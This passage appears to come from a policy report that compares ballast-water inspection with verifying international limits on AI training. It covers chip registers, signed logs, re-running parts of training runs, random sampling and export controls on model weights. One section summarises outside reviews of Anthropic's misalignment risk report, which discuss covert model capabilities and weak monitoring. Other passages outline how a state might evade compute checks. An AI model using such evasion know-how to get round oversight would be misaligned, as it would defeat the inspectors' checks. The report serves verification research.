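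Approved equipment can also fail without negligence. Brookes Bell describes a system that made chlorine from the salt in sea water. It had type approval, and the installers had commissioned it correctly, but it stopped working in icy water with too little salt. In the same article, Brookes Bell says that up to 40 per cent of systems fail port inspections, but gives no source. That looks high compared with the Asia-Pacific results, even though those include paperwork faults.

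The campaign's detention rates also look low compared with the results from Chen and co-authors, who report that about half of sampled discharges failed. Their sample may not represent the world fleet, and a failed test alone has seldom led to a penalty. Still, a detention rate of around 1 per cent or less is very weak evidence of how many ships meet D-2.

### Biological tests at surveys

In spring 2026, the 84th session of IMO's environment committee (MEPC 84) approved amendments that would add biological testing to the routine surveys required for the certificate. A ship already has a survey each year, with a more thorough one about halfway through the certificate's five-year life and another at renewal. According to *IMO MEPC 84*, a customer briefing from the classification society DNV, the halfway and renewal surveys would test whether the discharge meets D-2. Systems that use chemicals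 would also need yearly sampling for residues in the treated water, and discharging more than the approved concentration could count as a violation. The amendments were due for adoption in November 2026 and would probably take effect in spring 2028.

Since 2022, a newly fitted system has had to pass a biological test at commissioning, but the Convention has not required another at later surveys. A ship could therefore renew its certificate after five years without anyone checking again for living organisms in its discharge. Governments would have little reason to add the new tests if they thought a working system and complete documents were enough.

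Surveyors would also have to confirm that the system is correctly installed and maintained, and check its maintenance records. The certificate would give the system's approval number, the date of approval and the government that granted it, so a port officer could look up the approval instead of relying on the crew's account.

The tests should make the certificate better evidence, because owners would have to repair failing systems to renew their certificates. But if a ship discharges ballast 20 times a year, the surveys would test only two of its 100 discharges over five years. The owner would know roughly when each test was due, and might be able to service the filters first and arrange the test in a port with clear water. Classification societies would carry out most of the surveys, and would still have the same conflict of interest.

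A port State officer can sample the ballast water a ship has just brought in without warning. Under the amended rules, the officer would still have to accept a valid certificate, and a count only slightly above the limit would still be weak evidence of a violation. Port States could reduce both problems by running quick tests on many more ships and saving detailed counts for those that fail badly. This would cost more than checking record books, but port States would learn how much of the fleet meets D-2.

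## What an inspection of a training cluster could check

Premise 3 requires a check that is quick and doesn't expose the owner's secrets. At a training cluster, protecting the secrets is much harder than being quick. A port State officer has a day or two with a ship, but a large training run lasts for weeks or months and the cluster stays in one place, so inspectors have more time. The officer also has little use for a ship's secrets, whereas a cluster's weights, data and code are very valuable, and the inspectors may come from a country that would like to have them.

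The steps of a ship inspection have rough counterparts in the inspection of a training cluster. A register of chips and clusters, together with outside audits of developers' safety claims, could serve as the certificate, and signed logs of the chips' work could serve as the record book. To check more than documents, an inspector could repeat part of the training and compare the results, which is the closest counterpart to sampling the ballast water. Governments could set up a register fairly soon, but the logs and repeat runs depend on technology that is mostly unfinished.

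### Registers, custody records and location checks

Every large merchant ship has an identification number that it keeps for life, whatever its name, owner or flag. AI chips would need something similar. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement that would begin with unique identifiers and a register for the most advanced chips, then add custody records and random audits, and later add features built into the chips. Under it, countries without certified rules for their own developers could not import the chips.

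A custody record would list a chip's serial number, its successive owners, the building that houses it and the date of every move. Inspectors could test these records much as accountants test an inventory. They would pick chips from the register and look for them in the building, which reveals chips that have gone missing. They would also pick chips in the building and look for them in the register, which reveals chips that nobody declared. Neither test helps with a building that the inspectors don't know about, so they also have to start from the factory:

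unaccounted chips = chips made − chips found − chips scrapped

Suppose factories had made five million H100-class chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 50,000 could still perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about 58 days. A register therefore has to be nearly complete to offer much reassurance, and manufacturers have already sold a great many chips without such records.

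AI chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. If governments let them in, inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips are not moved.

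A chip could also report its own location. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a private key (a secret number stored in its hardware), and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from it. Using servers in several places narrows the area down. Inspectors can learn roughly where a chip is without entering the building, but not what it is doing. The method also depends on keeping the private key inside the chip, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the main security problem. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country its chips are in. A treaty would need a version that owners could not decline or tamper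 with.

### Outside audits of safety claims

A ship's certificate also shows that someone with technical knowledge has examined the equipment. The closest AI practice is the outside review of a developer's safety case, and a recent example concerns Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

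METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

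The audit therefore did more than endorse the company's conclusion, and even a small amount of non-public material was useful. But it fell short of a ship survey. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A surveyor who read the owner's account of a treatment system without boarding the ship would be in a similar position. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

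A larger difficulty is that nobody has agreed what such an audit should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A surveyor can see whether a filter is in place, but an auditor judging whether a threat analysis is "sufficient" can only give an opinion, and a rival government's auditor might well disagree.

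Other facts about a cluster are easier to certify. An auditor can confirm how many chips it has, who operates it, how much compute a declared run used and whether the developer carried out the tests it promised. An international certificate should start with these facts, with opinions about a model's safety attached as a separate document.

Companies have shown some willingness to admit outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents that developers use internally. All four companies and METR are American, so their cooperation is fairly weak evidence that any of the four would admit an inspector whom the Chinese government had helped to choose, or that a Chinese developer would admit METR.

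### Logs that the chips sign

A ship's crew writes its ballast record book, but in a training cluster the chips could record the log. The usual proposal relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

A chip could hash the weights in its memory from time to time, sign each hash with its private key, and log it. An inspector who read the log would learn almost nothing about the model, but the developer could not later substitute different weights, because their hash would not match. Hashes that keep changing would also be a sign of training, since a chip that only runs a finished model holds the same weights each time.

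Belfield describes a lighter version, in which auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymous reports of how much the chips are in use. They could test the reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with a run that nobody declared. The auditors learn whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing.

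Inspectors could use either kind of log for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. They would add up the declared work that they have confirmed, subtract it from what the chips could have done, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run. For example, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors confirm how 95 per cent of the chips' time was used, the remaining 5 per cent allows about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold but above the European Union's.

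Ten such clusters, each with 5 per cent of its time unexplained, would together have enough unexplained compute to reach California's threshold as well. Compute accounting therefore has to cover a whole country, and the larger the country's stock of chips, the smaller the share that inspectors can leave unexplained. A port State can assess each ship separately, because how much one ship may discharge does not depend on the ballast aboard another.

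### Re-running part of a training run

A signed log shows that a chip held certain weights at a certain time, but not how those weights were produced. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a six-step procedure for checking that as well.

1. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
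2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and a series of copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of chip owners. They confirm each chip's identity, look for signs that someone has altered it, and read its snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the developer identifies the run and the moment it came from.
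5. On a separate cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors load the last copy of the weights saved before that moment. They run the recorded data through the model with the recorded settings, and compare the weights that result with the developer's next saved copy and with the snapshot.
6. If everything matches, they use the record to determine whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by calculating its total compute.

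A snapshot that fits no declared run is a sign of undeclared training. The re-run checks that each saved copy follows from the one before it by ordinary training on the stated data. Without this check, a developer could hand over an invented history. The hope is that inventing a history that passes would take about as much work as training honestly.

Inspectors can reduce the compute they need by checking only part of a run. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 copies of the model over a run of 10^26 FLOP and inspectors re-ran ten of the intervals between them. They would need about 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 29 days. For a model with 400 billion weights, the saved copies would take up 800 terabytes. Many training methods also need running averages to restart, and saving those would bring the total to several times that. The storage would still cost little compared with the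 run.

The re-run will not match exactly. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding differs slightly when thousands of chips add numbers in a different order. These differences grow as training continues, so inspectors have to keep the intervals short and decide in advance how large a difference to accept. Accepting a larger difference reduces false accusations but makes the check easier to pass dishonestly. D-2 test results are similarly ambiguous around ten organisms per cubic metre.

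Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested related methods for checking what data had gone into a model. In experiments with fairly small language models, their checks caught every attack on such proofs that researchers had described by then. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, still lists detecting deceptive code and data as an open problem, along with building the trusted clusters that step 5 requires. A government therefore could not rely on this procedure today as a port State can rely on a microscope.

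### How many chips to check

The attraction of random checks is that a small number can protect a very large cluster. If a share f of the registered chips took part in an undeclared run and inspectors choose n chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those chips is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose that 5 per cent of the chips took part. One check has a 95 per cent chance of missing them, and the chance that 59 checks all miss them is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. So 59 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The total number of chips hardly affects the result, provided it is much larger than the number of checks.

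| Share of registered chips in the undeclared run | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share used in the undeclared run. A run on 20,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. Those chips would be 5 per cent of the total in a country with 400,000 registered chips, but 1 per cent in a country with two million. To find the run in the larger country, inspectors would need to check 299 chips, about five times as many as in the smaller one, which is still a modest number out of two million.

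The calculation assumes above all that every chip is on the register. If the run took place entirely on unregistered chips, inspectors have no chance of finding it, however many registered chips they check. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, without the operator influencing the choice, and that the snapshots go back far enough to cover the run.

The calculation also assumes that each check is reliable. If a check recognises an offending chip only half the time, 59 checks will find one about 78 per cent of the time, and it takes 119 to get back to 95 per cent. That is tolerable if the failures are independent. If they share a cause, such as a firmware flaw in every chip of one model, extra checks add nothing.

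False alarms may cause more trouble than missed violations, because chips malfunction and records get lost. If a compliant chip fails its check one time in a hundred, 59 checks in a fully compliant country have about a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. A treaty would need a procedure for following up a failure before anyone called it a violation, much as a port State officer needs clear grounds before a detailed inspection. It would also need a way to end the inquiry, since the checks would do little to deter a government that could dismiss every failure as a malfunction.

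### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues recommend using several verification methods at once because any one may fail. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and considered computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. They say inspectors must confirm that declared work followed the rules and happened as the operator described it, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. Six kinds of evidence could help inspectors do this.

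| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Most complete view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems, and one side may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips and look for discrepancies | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
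| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run some declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Probably need trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
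| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their usual means | May need no consent | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss fewer than 2 per cent. In practice, the layers would not be fully independent. A fault in the chip register would weaken several of them, and a host State that stopped cooperating could disable the taps and sensors and end the interviews on the same day. This would arouse suspicion, but the other States would have lost most of their evidence.

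Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to each difficulty they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and device-based layers until engineers have done a lot more work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Ship inspectors also rely on people, for example when an officer asks an engineer to start the treatment system and watches the result. But someone who reports a secret national AI project might face a charge of treason, a risk that a ship's engineer seldom runs by answering honestly.

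Scher and Thiergart also judged how soon various methods could be ready. They assumed that a well-resourced government would try to defeat them.

| Method | Assessment by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible immediately, with access to the buildings |
| Location checks built into chips | Probably need better chip security first |
| Restricting data links between groups of chips | Probably workable with minor changes to existing technology |
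| Secure processor beside each AI chip | One version could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips |
| Recognising training from power use | Probably difficult, but more feasible with temporary access to code |
| Re-running declared work | Requires a data centre that both sides trust, "a tall order" |
| Testing models in a sealed part of a chip | Simple versions likely soon, but existing chips may not withstand a hostile state |

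The secure processor in the table could save snapshots of an AI chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Such a device could enforce a rule as well as check compliance with it. This worries Baker and colleagues because whoever controlled the device would have great power over other people's computing. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

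Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research before anyone could use them, and that the exceptions mostly involve letting people into buildings. They argue that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If they are right, a treaty could begin with intrusive visits and relax them as the instruments improved. This order would be easier technically than diplomatically, since it would require the most trust at the start.

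### What a fixed site makes easier

A port State officer inspects a ship with portable equipment before it sails, but inspectors at a cluster can install cameras, meters and seals and leave them in place between visits. They can record normal operation and investigate any changes. If a result is doubtful, they can return the following week, whereas a port State officer usually can't take a second sample of the same ballast water.

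Electricity use is especially helpful to check because it limits how much computing a site can have done. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw as much as 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 49 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A site whose meter recorded a tenth of that over the year cannot have done the run on those chips. High electricity use does not prove that a training run took place, because chips used to answer customers' questions also draw a lot of power.

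Satellites can also photograph a large site's construction work, cooling equipment and power lines, and tax and planning records often reveal the rest. Belfield expected that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people. Nobody could conceal that for long in one place. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat satellite images as a supplement to the main layers, which makes sense because a picture of a data centre shows its size but not what its chips are doing.

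Stopping a cluster would be expensive. If chips rent for $2 an hour, an idle day for 100,000 of them costs $4.8 million, compared with perhaps $20,000 for a bulk carrier. But almost none of the proposed checks require a stop. Cameras and meters can operate during training, and the re-run takes place on other machines. Operators routinely replace faulty chips, so they could also give up a few for examination. An AI treaty would probably need a compensation clause like the one for undue delay to ships, but the clause would seldom apply.

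Inspectors would still face a deadline, as ship inspectors do with ballast samples. A re-run that takes 29 days may end after the developer has finished training and copied the weights. Frequent checks during a run would give more warning than one thorough check at the end.

### Keeping trade secrets

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how access and openness can conflict. In November, METR published two documents based on much wider access than the October reviewers had. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

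In the companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also reported that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

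That arrangement may be good enough for readers who trust METR. A rival government would be less satisfied, because it would have to accept another party's judgement of ambiguous evidence it could not see. If it sent its own experts instead, they would learn things that could speed up their own country's developers, which is what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

The technical answer is to have a machine process the secret data and output only whether the rule was kept. In Shavit's procedure, the trusted cluster does this. Each side would have to be sure that the cluster's results were accurate and that it leaked nothing, but it is very hard to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. The two sides might not need to trust the same chip, however. Each could supply its own device to make the same calculation, and simple equipment that both sides can inspect would control what data goes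 in and out. The inspectors would accept a result only if the devices agreed.

Inspectors could also use cryptography. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. It keeps the weights secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would let an outside evaluator confirm, for instance, that the model it tested is the one customers are using.

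Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests of the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for each token. The operator first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a checker can verify it in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

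Producing the proofs takes far more computing than checking them. Per chip, it takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested, so nobody would prove every response. If inspectors picked one response in a thousand and asked for its proof, the operator would need about 7 per cent more computing, which it might accept.

FlashProve covers the use of a finished model, not its training. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, so it would need more than 4,000 years to prove 15 trillion training tokens, even without the work of adjusting the weights. Pogorelec reports that the team wrote a formal proof that the protocol is sound, but does not promise that the paper, the formal version and the code all match. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a treaty under which such a proof might one day support an accusation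 would need stronger assurance.

Even a check that reveals only yes or no can lead to the exposure of the data it was supposed to protect. If the answer is no, the accused developer will want to show that the machine was wrong, and may have to reveal that data to do so. An honest developer could therefore lose secrets because of a wrong result. The parties could agree in advance to disclose evidence in stages, starting with the least sensitive, and have a neutral expert see the rest.

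### Undeclared sites and distributed training

All these checks work best on chips that inspectors already know about. Inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster through gaps in the custody records or through electricity use, satellite images and informants.

A single very large site would be hard to hide because of its power demand. But Scher and Thiergart warn that separate groups of as few as 5,000 chips might combine for a large training run. At 700 watts each, 5,000 H100s draw 3.5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, although slow links between sites would leave the chips idle some of the time.

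Setting a minimum size for inspection is hard because several small clusters can be used together for one training run. The Convention can exempt ships below 400 gross tonnage from surveys because small ships don't combine to carry a large ship's ballast. If inspectors ignored clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips, a country that wanted to break the rules would have a reason to build below that size. If they included every cluster of more than 1,000 chips, they would have to visit many more sites, most of them belonging to universities, banks and other owners that aren't competing to build advanced AI.

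Restricting the data links at registered sites may help. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. Chips that answer customers' questions mostly send text, which takes up little space, but groups of chips that train a model together must regularly exchange adjustments to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, one full set of adjustments is 800 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send at one megabyte a second. Methods that exchange less data would weaken the restriction, so its designers would have to keep up with research. A slow link would also hamper anyone trying to copy the weights out of the building.

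Inspectors could enforce such a restriction by examining cables and switches, without seeing any code. The restriction probably fits premise 3 best among the technical proposals, and it is particularly well suited to data centres that run finished models. It cannot be used where a developer has permission to train, because training needs the fast connections.

To find sites that are not on the register, governments would have to rely mainly on custody records, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. Those methods have uncovered secret weapons programmes before, sometimes after many years. But nobody can calculate their chance of success in advance, as one can for 59 random checks of registered chips. A government would therefore have to decide whether to hold back its own developers without knowing how likely an unregistered site was to be found.

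## Controls on moving model weights across borders

Premise 4 is that a state can stop things from crossing its border. A port State can keep foreign ballast water out of its harbour because officers can reach the ship before the crew pump the water out of its tanks. It is not obvious what crossing a border means for model weights, because a copy can leave a country while the original stays. A state would have to define the act it wants to control and find a way to detect it in time.

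### What the ballast rules leave alone

The Convention regulates the discharge of ballast water, not its presence aboard. Article 3.2(f), in the text from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, excludes permanent ballast water in sealed tanks that a ship does not discharge. This water may hold many foreign organisms, but they can't start an invasion while the tank stays sealed.

Under an exception in Regulation A-3.5, a ship may discharge untreated ballast water at the place where it took on all of that water, provided the crew have not mixed it with unmanaged water from elsewhere. The discharge then returns only organisms that were already there. If the crew have mixed the water, they must manage the water from other areas in the usual way.

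Both exceptions have reasonable equivalents in AI. Weights used to answer questions without leaving a secure data centre are rather like permanent ballast, which steadies the ship without being discharged. The reasoning behind A-3.5 would exempt a model that adds no new capability at the destination, for instance because anyone there can already download an equally capable one.

Two other provisions could be useful in an AI treaty. Regulation A-3.2 excuses an accidental discharge that results from damage to the ship, if the crew took all reasonable precautions before and after and nobody in charge caused the damage wilfully or recklessly. The crew must still record the discharge. Regulation A-4 lets Parties exempt ships that sail only between specified ports, for up to five years, after assessing the risk and consulting any state that might be harmed. An AI treaty could treat the theft of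 weights like an accidental discharge, and could treat a company that regularly copies weights between its own data centres like a ship on a fixed route. Five years would be far too long for the company's exemption, though, because it would replace its models several times in that period.

### What counts as a weight transfer

A transfer of model weights can change the country where a copy is stored, who controls it, or both. If an American developer copies a model from Virginia to its own data centre in Ireland, it still controls the copy in Ireland. If a foreign company buys the developer, the buyer gains control of the weights even though no file has moved.

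Companies copy model weights to their own servers in other countries partly so that customers there get faster answers. Even within one company, the new host State gains legal power over the building, and local staff and contractors gain access to the machines. It makes sense to count this copying as a transfer and allow it on conditions, much as regulation A-4 does for ships.

Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal would not go ahead. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, 荣 (2026) writes that the affair pushed China towards tighter export rules for AI.

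Publishing model weights is clearly a transfer, because it gives a copy to every country and every holder at once. Theft is also a transfer, but thieves won't apply for licences, so the rule has to apply to the developer. Following regulation A-3.2, a treaty could excuse a developer that took reasonable precautions and promptly reported the loss, and penalise one that was reckless.

No weights are transferred when a customer abroad sends a question to a model through an interface and gets text back. The customer may still do harm with the answer. But the developer can monitor requests, refuse them or close the account, whereas nobody supervises a person who holds the weights.

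The hardest case to control is a new model trained on another model's answers. DeepSeek trained a small model this way from its own larger one, using about 800,000 examples. A rival with enough accounts could similarly copy some of a model's ability without ever obtaining its weights. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens at four bytes each, the whole set would take up 16 gigabytes, less than 2 per cent of the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

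A treaty that counted this as a weight transfer would also have to count a large export of ordinary text as one. The treaty would probably do better to treat this as a misuse of access and require developers to look for customers who collect answers on an industrial scale. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because a customer can spread the requests over many accounts, each of which may look innocent.

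### How long a transfer takes

The time to move a model depends on its size and the speed of the link:

transfer time = number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 / link speed in bits per second

A trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, which crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The times in the table are for a link running at full speed throughout.

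| Model | Size | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion weights, two bytes each | 0.8 terabytes | 18 hours | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 2 trillion weights, one byte each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

The slowest of these links is ordinary home broadband. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would halve the transfer times but reduce quality somewhat. A drive that fits in a coat pocket can hold any of the three models.

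Border authorities have very little information with which to detect a transfer of model weights. Customs officers don't read data, and if the sender encrypts the file, a network operator sees only its size and destination. A terabyte of weights is about as much data as 300 hours of high-definition video, which would not stand out in a large company's traffic. A bulk carrier, by contrast, is at sea for days or weeks, and the port State can require a report before it arrives.

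### Copying compared with breeding

Model weights, like invasive species, are hard to remove once released. Nobody has cleared the zebra mussel from the Great Lakes. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others kept circulating.

A rule like D-2, which reduces the number of organisms released without bringing it to zero, would accomplish little against transfers of model weights. Each mussel larva has only a small chance of founding a population, so a treatment system that kills 99 per cent of them lowers the risk. But if a government stopped 99 of 100 attempted transfers, the hundredth recipient would still have the whole model and could supply it to the other 99.

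Unlike mussels, which breed without anyone's help, model weights do nothing until an operator loads them onto chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip per hour, renting both servers costs $32 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford. A government that wanted to run a thousand instances at once would need about 16,000 chips, so limits on chips can still reduce the harm a stolen model does, even if they can't prevent all of it.

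Unlike invasive mussels, models also go out of date. A stolen model that was the best in the world may be unremarkable two years later, and by then defenders may have fixed the software flaws it could find. Delaying a transfer therefore has some value even when the weights are certain to spread eventually.

### The American rule of January 2025

A port State has its own reasons to keep out foreign larvae in ballast water, but a state that receives advanced model weights usually wants them. The state the weights leave is the one that objects, so governments have tried to control weights through export law.

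The United States set out the first general control on moving model weights across borders in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The bureau created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and the bureau would presume denial for most destinations.

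The bureau had two reasons for being so strict. First, a single diversion could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of all the model's capabilities, and further copies would be difficult to stop. Second, someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in against dangerous requests. A foreign rival who obtained the rest of the system, such as its design and supporting code, could do little without the weights.

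The rule was more lenient towards companies headquartered in the United States and 18 allied destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. If they met set security standards, they could keep copies of model weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on advanced chips that depended on American technology.

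The control did not cover foreign customers' use of models through interfaces. It also did not cover published weights, or published models that someone had modified with a fairly small amount of extra training. The bureau also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Regulation A-3.5 follows the same reasoning. Because of this last exemption, the control would have narrowed automatically as open models improved.

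The operation count included fine-tuning but left out the collection and curation of training data. A developer might have argued that this exclusion covered the compute a large model uses to write training examples for a smaller one. The European AI Act's preamble is clearer because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The department did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026, as Gayed told investors on 2 December in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The control on weights therefore has no enforcement record that treaty drafters could learn from.

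### From weights to access and chips

In the meantime, the department had issued a letter, dated 12 June 2026, requiring a licence for any export or transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The order led Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered transfers to any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The 2025 rule had exempted foreign employees of American companies.

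The order also restricted use, requiring Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It therefore applied to a German customer in Boston but not to an American in Berlin. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), extending technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model is unprecedented and raises legal questions.

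The order lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that it ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly withdraw a model whose weights are still with a developer in its own country. It also shows that such a control is crude when it counts access as a transfer, because American customers lost the models too.

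The rules that replaced the 2025 framework mainly concern chips. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on renting advanced chips through data centres in third countries. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

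Remote access to chips matters for controlling weights because a company can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and download the weights in minutes, without importing the chips. A control on who may rent the chips applies weeks or months earlier, while the company is still training the model and depends on someone else's data centre.

### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls. The Ministry of Commerce announcement (商务部, 2026) listed 23 AI technologies in large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and invited comments until 15 November. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and alter malicious software on their own.

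China's draft export controls have two lists of technologies. Exporting technologies on the restricted list requires a licence, while exporting those on the prohibited list is forbidden. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defence or core government work.

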